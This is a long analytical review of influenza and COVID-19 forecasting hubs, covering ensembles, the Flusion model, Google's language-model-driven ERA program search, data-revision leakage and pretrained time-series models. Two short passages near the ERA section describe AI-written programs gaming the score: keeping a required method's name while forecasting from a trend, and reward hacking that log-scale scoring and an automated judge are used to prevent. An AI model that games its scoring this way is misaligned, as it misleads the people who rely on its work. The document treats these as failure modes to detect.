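Machine learning appears to have caught up, but the change of target and scoring rule in 2021–22 makes this uncertain. There were also few machine learning models to compare. In 2022–23, only two of the 16 eligible models were labelled as machine learning. Suppose the 16 were ranked by season score and compared with a rank-sum test, the kind of test that *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* uses. Of the 120 possible pairs of places for the two models, only first and second, or first and third, would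 show them to be better than the rest at the usual 5% threshold. Finding no difference between model types in such a season is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### 2021–22 and 2022–23: beating the baseline

Mathis and colleagues report that six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. CDC's ensemble is one of the successful models in each season, and the totals also include the baseline itself. Without those two, five of the 21 models that teams submitted beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23.

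The jump probably had as much to do with the flu as with the models. Hospitals only had to start reporting flu admissions in February 2022, so teams began the first season with almost no past admissions data. In the second season, weekly admissions rose from about 1,000 around the start of October to 26,600 in early December, then fell to 3,000 by the end of January. Persistence does badly when admissions change that quickly, so the share of models that beat it is a poor measure of progress from one year to the next.

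No eligible model was labeled as machine learning in 2021–22. Delphi's autoregressive model, CMU-TimeSeries, came first that season with a relative WIS of 0.74, ahead of the ensemble at 0.82. A mechanistic model, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, came first in 2022–23 at 0.61, but it had scored 1.02 the season before, slightly worse than the baseline. CMU-TimeSeries came second in 2022–23 at 0.67 and was the only model to beat the ensemble in both seasons.

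In 2022–23, MIGHTE-Nsemble, a combination of machine learning and statistical models, became the first model labeled as machine learning to beat CDC's ensemble at predicting hospital admissions. It won narrowly, scoring 0.73 to the ensemble's 0.77 (lower is better). The other model with that label, VTSanghani-ExogModel, scored 0.98, barely beating the baseline. Influpaint, which scored 1.05, used a type of neural network that generates images, but Mathis and colleagues list it as statistical.

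The ensemble's main strength was consistency. It beat or matched the baseline in 47 of 52 jurisdictions in 2021–22 and in all of them in 2022–23. In both seasons, roughly 79% of its forecasts ranked in the top half for the same place and week. Individual models were much more erratic, with relative WIS for single states ranging from 0.32 to more than 12.

### How Flusion won in 2023–24

According to CDC, the baseline beat nine of the 28 models submitted in the 2023–24 season, and the ensemble beat all but UMass-flusion. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes that model in enough detail to show where its advantage came from.

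The team's main problem was a lack of data. National reporting of hospital admissions began in 2020, and the pandemic suppressed flu for the first two years, so only one normal season was available for training. Two other measures went back much further. One was the rate of laboratory-confirmed flu admissions at a selected group of hospitals. The other was the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness multiplied by the share of laboratory tests positive for flu. The team put all three measures on a common scale and trained one model on the combined data from all places. The team used the two older measures only for past seasons, as extra examples of how flu rises and falls.

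The model used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether Christmas has passed or whether admissions rose last week, and gives a prediction for each resulting group. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Flusion's version used 114 predictors to estimate how much flu activity would change from the latest report. Flu often peaks near Christmas, and the five predictors the model used most included the week of the season and the time from Christmas.

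Each of the 23 quantiles had its own set of trees. For the quantile at level τ, training minimized a penalty on the gap between the forecast *q* and the outcome *z*:

$$\tau\,\max(z-q,\,0) + (1-\tau)\,\max(q-z,\,0).$$

At τ = 0.9, an outcome ten admissions above the forecast adds 9 to the penalty, while one ten below adds 1. The trees therefore learn to set a forecast that outcomes exceed about one time in ten. The WIS is twice the average of this penalty over all 23 quantiles, so apart from the change of scale, the team trained the model on the same rule FluSight would use to score it. To make the results more stable, the team repeated the fit 100 times on random selections of 70% of past seasons and took the median.

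Flusion averaged this model's forecasts with those of a Bayesian autoregression and a second gradient boosting model, which wasn't given the current level of flu. On the original scale, Flusion's relative WIS was 0.61, about 17% lower than the 0.73 of CDC's ensemble (lower is better). Its intervals were slightly too wide, with 96.7% of outcomes falling inside its 95% intervals.

After the season, Ray and colleagues reran the forecasts with parts of the system removed, using only data that had been available each week:

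| Version | Relative WIS |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting without corrections for uneven reporting in the older measures | 0.600 |
| Full Flusion | 0.622 |
| Main gradient boosting model alone | 0.625 |
| Gradient boosting, trained separately for each state | 0.780 |
| Autoregression alone, trained on hospital admissions | 0.815 |
| Gradient boosting, trained on hospital admissions only | 0.857 |
| Persistence baseline | 1.000 |

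Ray and colleagues credit the win mainly to gradient boosting trained jointly on several data sources and places. Combining different models added little, and the corrections for uneven reporting made the forecasts slightly worse.

The two models just above the baseline in the table learned from the same hospital admissions in all places, and the classical autoregression did better than gradient boosting. Machine learning pulled ahead only when it had many more seasons to learn from. The comparison is incomplete because the autoregression never had the older data. Statistical models can use such data too, and Delphi later added the same kinds of older records to one of its autoregressions. The experiment does show that a flexible method alone would not have won in 2023–24, because without the extra data it would have trailed CDC's ensemble.

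Gradient boosting was already standard in other areas of forecasting when Flusion appeared. Most of the top entries in the M5 competition, a large contest in forecasting retail sales, had used it, and Flusion co-author Russell Wolfinger had co-written the winning solution to the part of the contest on uncertainty. Ray and colleagues applied the method to flu and solved the flu-specific problem of a short data record. They caution that their result covers only one season in one country.

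### 2024–25 and 2025–26

Which model led in 2024–25 depends on who scored the forecasts and how. The field was large, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) lists 34 forecasts from 29 groups for that week. Delphi, which also competed, reported that PSI-PROF, from Predictive Science, had the best average WIS at 128.6, compared with 139.7 for Delphi's own model and 140.8 for CDC's ensemble. A different model, CEPH-Rtrend_fluH, led on the average error of the median forecast.

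*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, which treats a flu season as a picture, with weeks along one side, states along the other and brightness showing admissions. Influpaint uses a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many AI image generators, trained to turn random noise into realistic seasons. To forecast, it keeps the weeks already observed fixed and fills in the rest of the picture.

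Influpaint's live results varied widely from season to season. It came 9th of 17 in 2022–23 and 24th of 27 in 2023–24. In 2024–25 it was first of 36 on average WIS but 11th on relative WIS, at 0.71. The gap between the two ranks may come from missing forecasts, since a model could qualify with only 70% of them, and a plain average depends on which weeks a team skipped. Influpaint's intervals were also far too narrow, with only 53% of outcomes falling inside its 90% intervals and 15% inside its 50% intervals. Its median forecasts were close enough to the outcomes to earn a good score anyway, but a hospital relying on the 90% intervals would have seen outcomes fall outside them almost half the time.

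Additional training data helped Influpaint, as it had helped Flusion. Lemaitre and Lessler had only 20 records of real seasons, so they added 1,240 seasons simulated by other models, many of them mechanistic. In retrospective tests, training on a mix of 30% real and 70% simulated data gave a WIS about 8% lower than training on real data alone. Training on simulated data alone gave worse forecasts than training on the 20 real records. The two most successful academic machine learning entries of these seasons therefore both depended on substitutes for flu seasons they lacked, and some of Influpaint's came from the kind of mechanistic models that machine learning is supposed to replace.

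Influpaint also shows how much better a model can look in a retrospective test. A later version, run on 2023–24 with fully corrected data, would have come fifth of 33, whereas the live version finished near the bottom. The later version was a better model, but Lemaitre and Lessler had also compared design choices on the same two seasons. Corrected data alone can improve a model's score by more than the best live model's lead over the official forecast. When Delphi gave one of its 2024–25 models the final counts instead of the provisional ones, the model's score improved by about 20%, while PSI-PROF's lead over CDC's ensemble that season was about 9%.

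Even live margins of this size are uncertain. Delphi found that a single model's scores varied so much between places and weeks that their standard deviation was often larger than their mean, and it warned against reading much into season averages. Two models' scores tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them is less noisy than either score alone. Still, a few bad weeks in large states can determine how the top models rank.

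In 2025–26, as CDC reported, Google's system came first and the ensemble seventh.

### COVID-19 and other hubs

Forecasters in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had a harder task than those in FluSight because the disease was new and governments kept changing restrictions. Even so, about two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat persistence at forecasting weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The hub's ensemble did best, with a relative WIS of 0.61. Seven individual models reached 0.75 or better, including GT-DeepCOVID, which used deep learning, and mechanistic models such as UMass-MechBayes.

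This seems to contradict the earlier finding that about two-thirds of CDC-listed COVID-19 models failed to beat persistence, but that study measured percentage errors in case forecasts. Deaths are easier to forecast, since most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected and many are already in the case counts. Almost all the models that the hub evaluated on deaths used case data.

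Europe's COVID-19 hub collected forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. Across countries, outcomes and horizons, the participating models had a median score of 1.04, slightly worse than persistence, which scores 1. The ensemble that combined these models had a median score of 0.71. It beat 84% of the models' scores for cases and 92% for deaths.

Its successor, RespiCast, covers influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 European countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) reports that the ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks of the 2023–24 and 2024–25 winters, though its prediction intervals were generally too narrow. The ensemble's lead shrank in some weeks, probably in part because fewer teams submitted forecasts.

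Results for ensembles were less favorable in Germany's hub in 2024–25. Eight models forecast doctor visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Most beat simple benchmarks, and most differences from the persistence baseline were statistically significant once the analysis included separate age groups. The ensemble was among the best forecasts, but Schienle notes that, unlike ensembles in earlier projects, it did not consistently beat individual models. For COVID-19 admissions in the United States that winter, Delphi found that the ensemble ranked first with an average WIS of 35.2, followed by UMass-ar6_pooled with 37.8.

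The results are hard to compare directly because the hubs forecast different things and score them differently:

| Live test | Outcome forecast | Scoring | Submitted models ahead of the baseline | Place of the hub's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight 2021–22 | Flu hospital admissions | Relative WIS, original scale | 5 of 21 | 2nd |
| FluSight 2022–23 | Flu hospital admissions | Relative WIS, original scale | 11 of 16 | 5th |
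| FluSight 2023–24 | Flu hospital admissions | Relative WIS, log scale | 19 of 28 | 2nd |
| FluSight 2024–25 | Flu hospital admissions | WIS, original scale | No comparable count | About 9% behind the leader |
| FluSight 2025–26 | Flu hospital admissions | Relative WIS, log scale | 12 of 39 in every jurisdiction, counting the ensemble | 7th |
| US COVID-19 hub, 2020–21 | Deaths | Relative WIS, original scale | About two-thirds of 27 | 1st |
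| European COVID-19 hub, 2021–22 | Cases and deaths | Relative WIS, original scale | Median score 1.04, so fewer than half | Ahead of 84% of scores for cases and 92% for deaths |
| RespiCast, 2023–25 | Influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections | WIS and absolute error | No comparable count | 1st in most countries and weeks |
| German hub, 2024–25 | Doctor visits and severe hospital cases | Comparison with several simple benchmarks | Most of 8 | Among the best |

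The 2025–26 count comes from a stricter test than the 19 of 28 two seasons earlier, so it is no sign of decline.

### How much do ensembles add?

If ensembles are the best alternative already available, the case for a new AI model depends partly on how good they are. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) think people overrate them. They point out in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* that the US ensemble was only about 1% more accurate than the best single model during the pandemic. The average error of its median forecasts of deaths was 0.66 times the baseline's, compared with 0.67 for the best single model. CDC's flu ensemble has often ranked below individual models.

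Dudley and Eisenberg blame correlated errors, which they trace partly to a shortage of distinct methods. In a sample of COVID-19 case models, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four groups of similar ones, the average correlation within groups was 0.91, so dozens of models amounted to only a few distinct forecasts.

To show how much this hurts accuracy, they imagine 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each only 5% better than the baseline. They calculate that the average of these models would have an error of 0.95 ÷ 28, or about 0.03 of the baseline's. But the typical error falls only with the square root of the number of models, so the correct figure is about 0.18. Their general point holds, because 0.18 is still far better than the real ensemble's 0.66.

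The formula for correlated errors given earlier comes much closer to the real result. The median COVID-19 model had an error of 0.87 relative to the baseline. With 28 models and a correlation of 0.60, the expected error of their average is

$$0.87\sqrt{0.60 + \frac{0.40}{28}} \approx 0.68.$$

The match with 0.66 is partly luck, since the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the errors from forecasts of deaths. But the calculation explains why the ensemble and the best model nearly tied. At this correlation, an ensemble has about 22% less error than a typical member, so a single model needs a similar advantage to match it, and the best COVID-19 model had 23% less error than a typical one.

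The main reply to the objection is that the best model is known only afterward. Dudley and Eisenberg accept this themselves as a sound reason for combining models. An agency in October has to choose among models whose results for the coming season don't exist yet, so the fairer comparison is with what it would get from a typical choice:

| Test | Best submitted model | Ensemble | Median submitted model |
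|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight 2021–22, relative WIS | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| FluSight 2022–23, relative WIS | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| FluSight 2023–24, relative WIS, original scale | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| US COVID-19 deaths, relative absolute error | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The flu ensemble's penalty was 32%, 8% and 22% lower than the median model's in the three seasons. Using the ensemble also protected CDC from choosing one of the worst models, which had relative scores of about 1.9 to 2.5. The ensemble's penalty was 11% to 26% larger than the best model's in the same seasons, which is roughly the improvement CDC would have gained by correctly picking the best model in October.

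An agency that relied each season on the previous season's winner would have had mixed results. This would have worked in 2022–23, when CMU-TimeSeries beat the ensemble again, but the agency would have missed MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which went from worse than the baseline to first place in a single year. It would have failed in 2023–24, because on CDC's scoring only Flusion beat the ensemble, and Flusion was new that season. In a retrospective test, researchers at the European COVID-19 hub gave more weight to models with better past scores, which made little difference to an ensemble that used medians. Past performance is evidently some guide to quality, but changes in models and in epidemics weaken it considerably from one season to the next.

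The machine learning systems MIGHTE-Nsemble, Flusion and Google's model each beat the ensemble in a season, but few people could have predicted that they would. To replace the ensemble, an AI model needs to stay ahead over several seasons, and so far none of the three has a published record of doing so.

Dudley and Eisenberg would rather change what hubs reward. They propose that hubs publish how much each model improves the ensemble, and that teams look for new data and methods even if doing so lowers their own rank. They also suggest giving more weight to models whose errors differ from those of other models.

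CDC's FluSight ensemble is currently an unweighted median, so one excellent model has little effect on it. If that model's forecast moves from below the median to above it, the median shifts only as far as the next value in line. This protects the official forecast from one very bad model, but it also limits how much the forecast can gain from one very good model, including one written by AI.

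## Google's AI-written models, from a disputed result to a live one

Google built Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), the system that came first in forecasting the 2025–26 flu season, to write many kinds of scientific programs, as long as a computer can score the results. Google has also used it on gene data, satellite images and zebrafish brain activity. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that *Nature* published the following year, reported an 11% lead over CDC's COVID-19 ensemble. Most of that lead probably came from corrected data that live forecasters had not had. A revised version then did well in live tests, which are much better evidence.

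### How ERA writes a forecasting program

A researcher gives ERA a description of the task, the data and a scoring rule. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then writes a Python program that makes the forecasts. ERA runs the program on past weeks, scores it with the WIS and stores it. Next it picks a stored program and has the language model rewrite it, with the old code and its score in the prompt. Each new version branches from the old one, so the versions form a tree. In the COVID-19 study each search produced 2,000 versions, although scores in ERA's searches generally stopped improving after 300 to 1,000.

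The tree search decides which version to develop next. Always choosing the best one would waste effort once that line of work had reached a dead end. ERA instead chooses the version *u* with the highest value of

$$R(u) + \frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}.$$

Here *R*(*u*) depends on how version *u* ranks among all those tried so far, and |*T*| is the number of versions in the tree. *V*(*u*) is one plus the number of versions descended from *u*, and *N* is the sum of *V* over the whole tree. The first term favors good versions, and the second favors versions that ERA has hardly developed.

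Suppose the tree has 100 versions, *N* is 400, and *R* runs from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best. If the best version has 29 descendants, its total is 1 + 20/(100 × 31), or about 1.01. A version with an *R* of 0.95 and no descendants has a total of 0.95 + 20/(100 × 2), or 1.05, so ERA would develop that one first. An undeveloped version with an *R* of 0.85 would total only 0.95, so ERA would not develop it yet. ERA can therefore go back to an older version when the newest ones stop improving, but it spends little time on bad ones.

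To see how much the search contributes, Aygün and colleagues compared it with a simpler plan, which was to ask for 1,000 separate programs and keep the best. They did this with five language models on a flu forecasting task, where a lower WIS is better:

| Language model | Best of 1,000 separate programs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.7 | 88.0 |
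| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 72.7 |

The search scored better with every model, though for Claude the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs (about one point). The choice of language model mattered at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs in the COVID-19 study, and replacing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the search's score on the flu task by 22%, where lower is better. Systems like ERA may therefore improve as language models do, even without new knowledge about flu.

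These scores come from the weeks the programs were selected to fit, so they don't show how well the programs would forecast new weeks. With thousands of attempts, some programs will fit past weeks well by luck, as some of the 50 million candidate queries for Google Flu Trends did. If 2,000 equally good programs had scores that differed only by independent chance, the best would score about 3.4 standard deviations better than the average. ERA's programs are closely related, which makes the effect smaller, but a fair test still requires weeks that weren't used in the search.

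Researchers can also give ERA ideas to work from. For COVID-19, Aygün and colleagues used the short public descriptions that forecasting teams had written for eight of the models in CDC's hub. The description of UMass-ar6_pooled, for example, specifies an autoregression on the fourth root of the counts, with the same coefficients everywhere. The researchers turned such descriptions into instructions by putting "Use a" in front of them. They then paired the resulting programs, had a language model explain how the two programs in each pair differed, and told ERA to combine the best parts of both. Two other Google AI tools, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, proposed further methods.

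People still set the task and the scoring rule, chose the eight models, filtered the AI tools' proposals and read the code to check that it followed the instructions. Many of the ideas also came from people, since the hybrids started from methods that outside forecasting teams had designed.

### The study of the 2024–25 COVID-19 season

Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, forecasting the current week and the next three. The programs used only past admissions and each place's population. For each part of the season, ERA searched for the program that did best over the preceding six weeks, and the researchers scored that program on the weeks that followed. The six-week window then moved forward. Because the search did not use the weeks being forecast, a program's lucky fit to the earlier weeks would not count toward its score.

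The resulting forecasts, called Google Retrospective in the study, had an average WIS of about 26, compared with 29 for CDC's ensemble, and were better than the ensemble's in most states. The ensemble was a strong benchmark, because Delphi had ranked no individual model above it for that winter.

A separate test covered three weeks in April 2025 and compared many ERA programs, which the researchers had selected on the six weeks before. Fourteen of them beat CDC's ensemble:

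- ten hybrids of two existing models
- three programs based on ideas from the other AI tools
- one rewritten version of an existing model

Eleven of 26 hybrids did better than both of the models they came from. The successful ones most often used UMass-ar6_pooled and a very simple Carnegie Mellon model that forecasts from historical averages for the time of year. Aygün and colleagues suggest that such models provide a stable base to which a more complex method can add short-term corrections.

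The 14 models are weaker evidence than the season-long score, though the abstract mentions the models and omits the score. Each program made 624 forecasts (three weeks, four horizons and 52 places), all within one short stretch of spring, so a program that happened to suit that stretch would have looked good in most of them. The researchers also tried dozens of programs, so a few could have beaten the ensemble by luck, and nine did worse than the hub's baseline.

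Six of the eight rewritten models scored better than the originals that human teams had submitted. But the originals had to forecast from each week's provisional counts and the rewritten versions did not, so the better scores may not show that ERA can improve on experts' own methods.

### Corrected data and the 11% lead

Aygün and colleagues used the data available on May 1, 2025 for the whole season. They acknowledge in their methods section that this ignores how that data differed from what was available on each forecast date. The later data gave them an advantage over CDC's ensemble, whose members had submitted their forecasts live.

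In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) examined how much this mattered. Johannes Bracher is the lead author of the paper that set out the WIS for forecast hubs. Google's researchers gave Bracher and Funk the replication materials on request.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Hospitals in a state first report 60 admissions for the latest week and later correct the figure to 100. The following week has 110. Two forecasters use the same rule, which takes the last count as the median and sets the intervals at fixed percentages around it. One forecasts live, and the other forecasts months later from the corrected data.

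| | Live forecast | Retrospective forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Last count available | 60 | 100 |
| Median | 60 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 54–66 | 90–110 |
| 95% interval | 42–84 | 70–140 |
| Actual outcome | 110 | 110 |
| WIS from these two intervals | 39.6 | 4.7 |

The live forecaster's penalty is more than eight times as large, although neither forecaster has more skill than the other.

Something similar seems to have happened at Christmas 2024, since holiday reports are especially prone to later correction. For forecasts dated December 28, Google Retrospective had an average WIS of 49 and CDC's ensemble had 73. That date alone accounted for 28% of Google's total lead. Bracher and Funk also identified the nine combinations of state and week in which hospitals later corrected the last count by the most admissions. The faulty counts clearly distorted the ensemble's forecasts in those cases, and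 its average WIS was 189, compared with 88 for Google Retrospective. Those nine made up less than 1% of the 1,430 combinations in the test but accounted for 20% of the lead.

Removing the nine state-weeks would still leave a lead of about 9%, so a few extreme cases can't account for the whole result. The stronger evidence comes from sorting all the state-weeks by how much the last available count later changed. The relative WIS in this table compares Google Retrospective with CDC's ensemble instead of the baseline:

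| Later change in the last count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's forecasts were 31% better than the ensemble's where the last count had changed by more than a quarter, but no better where the data had barely changed. The pattern was similar when the change was measured in admissions, with a relative WIS of 0.81 where the count changed by more than 25 admissions and 1.01 where it changed by at most one.

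Bracher and Funk conclude that information leakage explains virtually the entire gain, which is slightly more than their table supports. In state-weeks where the last count changed by only 1–5%, Google still had an 8% lead. Leakage through the last count seems too small to produce that lead, because if a forecast would already be off by about 20%, an unrelated 5% error in its starting point raises the typical error only to about 20.6%. The rest could come from chance, corrections to earlier weeks, or a little real skill. In state-weeks where the count changed by ten admissions or fewer, the lead is only 2%.

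Weeks with large corrections may also be harder to forecast for other reasons. Christmas changes when people see a doctor as well as when hospitals file reports, and a better model might gain more in such weeks even with provisional data. Bracher and Funk did not rerun ERA with each week's data as they stood at the time, which would be a more direct check. Still, it is hard to explain without leakage why the lead was absent where data barely changed and largest where they changed most. Google Retrospective was probably about as good as CDC's ensemble, perhaps a few percent better.

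Bracher and Funk themselves call it impressive to match the ensemble. Google Retrospective did so with little more than past admissions, while the ensemble drew on the work of many expert teams. But nobody can be sure it would have done so live. Choosing a program by its score on corrected data does not favor programs that allow for revisions to the latest count, which live forecasters have to do every week. In Germany's 2024–25 hub, teams added a step to estimate the final values of provisional counts, and Schienle reports that some of these estimates were still too high in early January because of the Christmas break.

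Aygün and colleagues had argued in their study's supplement that the improvement came from better predictions and was not a statistical artifact. Bracher and Funk explicitly disagree. They offer in their manuscript to link to any reply from Aygün and colleagues, but it contains no such link. They do not dispute that ERA works, and they cite its later live results as convincing. They mainly object that studies using hub archives regularly make the same mistake and mention corrected data only as a limitation, when its effect can be as large as the reported improvement.

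### The live 2025–26 season

Google's first live season began in November 2025, when FluSight opened, and the company joined CDC's COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. CDC listed the flu entry, Google_SAI-FluEns, among the contributors to its forecast of December 10. Live submission rules out the leak that Bracher and Funk found, as well as a subtler one in which a language model draws on text about how the winter turned out.

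*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind these entries. ERA still wrote and improved the programs, but Google now combined several of them into an ensemble, whereas the 2024–25 study had selected a single winner for each period. Bracher and Funk point out that this was a substantial change of method. A program that scores best on six past weeks does so partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the following weeks. An average of several good programs depends less on any one lucky fit, and averaging helps more if the programs use different methods, as Martinson and colleagues say theirs did.

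They report that this ensemble consistently "matched or outperformed" CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. The wording allows for ties. Bracher and Funk go further in describing the same study and write that the system topped the leaderboard for each disease. The quality of the evidence differs between the three:

| Disease | Google's result | Who ranked the models |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | First of 39, with CDC's ensemble seventh | CDC |
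| COVID-19 | Top of the leaderboard | A public leaderboard run by a consultant to the project |
| RSV | Top, according to Bracher and Funk | Google's own analysis as of April 2026, when there was no public leaderboard |

The consultant is Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a co-author of Martinson and colleagues' study. Google Research disclosed the connection when it reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top for flu and COVID-19. The arrangement isn't ideal, but it is no reason to dismiss the results, because anyone can recompute the scores from the hubs' public files, and CDC did its own evaluation for flu.

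CDC published that evaluation on September 30, 2026. It covered forecasts that teams submitted from November 22 to May 20 for all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the nation as a whole. Shamsi, who helped lead the project, announced Google's win the same day.

The ensemble came seventh, so five models besides Google's finished ahead of it, more than in any season from 2021–22 to 2023–24. Google's first place is therefore more informative than its lead over the ensemble.

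### What "autonomous" means here

Martinson and colleagues call their system autonomous and contrast it with the human-curated hub ensembles. The word describes how ERA generates, tests and improves code, but five researchers led the forecasting work. Reich had earlier co-authored Flusion, the machine learning model that won in 2023–24. Their experience may have helped in choosing what the system should optimize and how to combine its programs. The live season was thus a test of AI-written models run by people who knew the field well. A health department with no modelers might get worse results from the same software.

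In the newer system, an automated judge checks during the search that each program follows the method it was supposed to use. Aygün and colleagues did this by hand in the earlier study. The check matters because the search selects programs only by their score. A language model told to build a model of how infection spreads might write one that keeps the name and a few of the equations but forecasts from a simple trend. Such a program could score well in an ordinary week, but it would lose a mechanistic model's ability to predict a peak.

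In retrospective tests, Martinson and colleagues also found that scoring on a log scale prevents reward hacking, in which a program earns a good score in an unintended way. The ordinary WIS probably encourages this, because a program can improve its score by fitting large states and peak weeks and neglecting everything else. CDC also uses the log scale, so Google was optimizing something close to the official rule, as Flusion's team had done.

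The RSV result may be the most interesting one for public health. CDC's RSV hub was new, and the system had little past data to learn from. Martinson and colleagues report that their system coped with this shortage, which had also been the main problem for Flusion's team. It may have done so because the language model was trained on many texts about how respiratory epidemics behave and could build this knowledge into its programs. However, RSV is well studied and returns most winters, so only the hospital data were scarce, whereas a new virus would also have little published research.

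### How much one live season can establish

The live record consists of one winter in one country, with three diseases. The 2024–25 study doesn't count as an earlier season for the winning system because it was retrospective and used corrected data, and Google changed the method afterward.

Luck could still explain first place on all three diseases, but it is a less likely explanation than it would be after a single win. How much less likely is hard to say. Suppose each hub had five equally good leading models, so that luck alone decided which came first. The chance of a particular model winning all three contests would be 1 in 125 if the results were independent, and 1 in 5 if the same model always won all three. The actual chance is somewhere between the two, because all three diseases are respiratory infections forecast over the same months and the same people built the entries, but the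 diseases' waves do not rise and fall exactly together.

A different model has led FluSight in each of the last five seasons, whichever of the competing rankings one uses for 2024–25, so no winner has repeated in four opportunities. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough method for estimating probabilities from short records, adds one success and one failure to the count and puts the chance of a repeat at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17%. A model that loses first place can still rank near the top, though. Mathis and colleagues found that the winner of 2021–22 came second the following year.

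Google may do better than that history suggests, because it can rerun its search whenever new data arrive and the language models that write the programs keep improving.

On the other hand, rivals can also use language models to write code. If they all do, Google's rank may fall while forecasts in general improve, and team rankings would not show that public benefit from AI. The hub ensembles could suffer, though, if many teams rely on a few similar language models, because the teams' errors may become more alike. By the formula given earlier, raising the correlation between 28 models' errors from 0.6 to 0.8 would cut their ensemble's advantage over a typical member from about 22% to about 10%.

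The live results are good evidence that AI-written programs can forecast as well as the best human teams, but much weaker evidence that they will stay ahead. The 2026–27 season, already under way, can provide a second test of the approach. It won't be an exact repeat if Google changes the system again, but human teams also revise their models between seasons.

Martinson and colleagues claim more broadly that automation removes the shortage of modelers and allows expert-level forecasting at unprecedented scale. Aygün and colleagues say that ERA can cut the time to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. They also warn that software that reduces the need for expertise makes it easier to use advanced models in dangerous fields.

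The live season tested the broader claim only in part, because every US state already had forecasts from dozens of teams. AI-written forecasts may add more value in counties and cities without existing forecasts. The alternative there is often last week's number, so even a system that only matched CDC's ensemble would be a real improvement. The gain could well be smaller than it is for states, though, because a county's counts are smaller and noisier.

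## What pretrained and language-based forecasting models add

ERA writes new programs for each disease. Several other groups instead train one model in advance and apply it to whichever disease comes up, often with no further training (zero-shot use). They hope to get around the shortage of past data that Flusion's team faced. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* discusses whether a single model could learn what outbreaks of different diseases have in common, then adapt to a new disease from very little data.

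Developers have tried to make up for the missing epidemic records with time series from other fields, simulated epidemics, and written information such as policy announcements. In tests on past data, the best number-based models have matched hub ensembles and sometimes beaten them when forecasting two or more weeks ahead, but few developers have published scores for live forecasts.

### Models pretrained on many time series

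Chronos-2, a neural network from Amazon, is small enough to run on a laptop. Amazon trained it on records of electricity use, taxi trips, weather, web traffic and other subjects, plus millions of artificial series. The real data included no disease records. But flu admissions, like many other series, have yearly cycles, sudden rises and gradual declines. A model that has already learned these patterns may need only a short history of a new series to make sensible forecasts.

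Chronos-2 first rescales each series by its own mean and standard deviation, so that large and small countries are on a comparable scale. It then cuts the series into blocks of 16 observations, or about four months of weekly data. Some layers of the network relate the blocks of one country's series to each other, and others relate different countries' blocks for the same months. The model then outputs 21 quantiles for each future week.

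In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested the model retrospectively on 67 weeks of RespiCast, the European forecasting hub, from October 2024 to January 2026, using the data as they stood on each date. The model performed about as well as the hub's ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons. Forecasting all the countries jointly improved its performance further.

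This is better evidence than Google's retrospective COVID-19 study, because archived data remove the advantage of corrected counts. Amazon had also described the model in a 2025 report, so the last weeks of the test came after the model's release, unless Amazon has changed it since. But a developer can still choose which replays to publish, and RespiCast's ensemble was easier to beat in weeks when few teams took part. Chronos-2 also gets worse with fewer than about ten observations, so it would be of little use in the first two months of a new disease if cases were counted weekly.

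Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, looked at what pretraining itself contributes. They forecast influenza-like illness in ten US regions from about 20 years of data, frozen as of each forecast date. Their measure was the mean squared error of single-number forecasts, where lower is better:

| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | Average, 1–4 weeks |
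|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| TimeLLM, built on the language model GPT-2 | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| Best older version of Chronos | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| iTransformer, no pretraining | 0.162 | 0.784 | 0.471 |
| iTransformer, pretrained on flu admissions | 0.138 | 0.702 | 0.422 |
| PatchTST, no pretraining | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on flu admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
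| MultiFoundationCore | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

iTransformer and PatchTST are neural networks designed for numerical series. MultiFoundationCore, the team's own system, combines several pretrained forecasters and came first.

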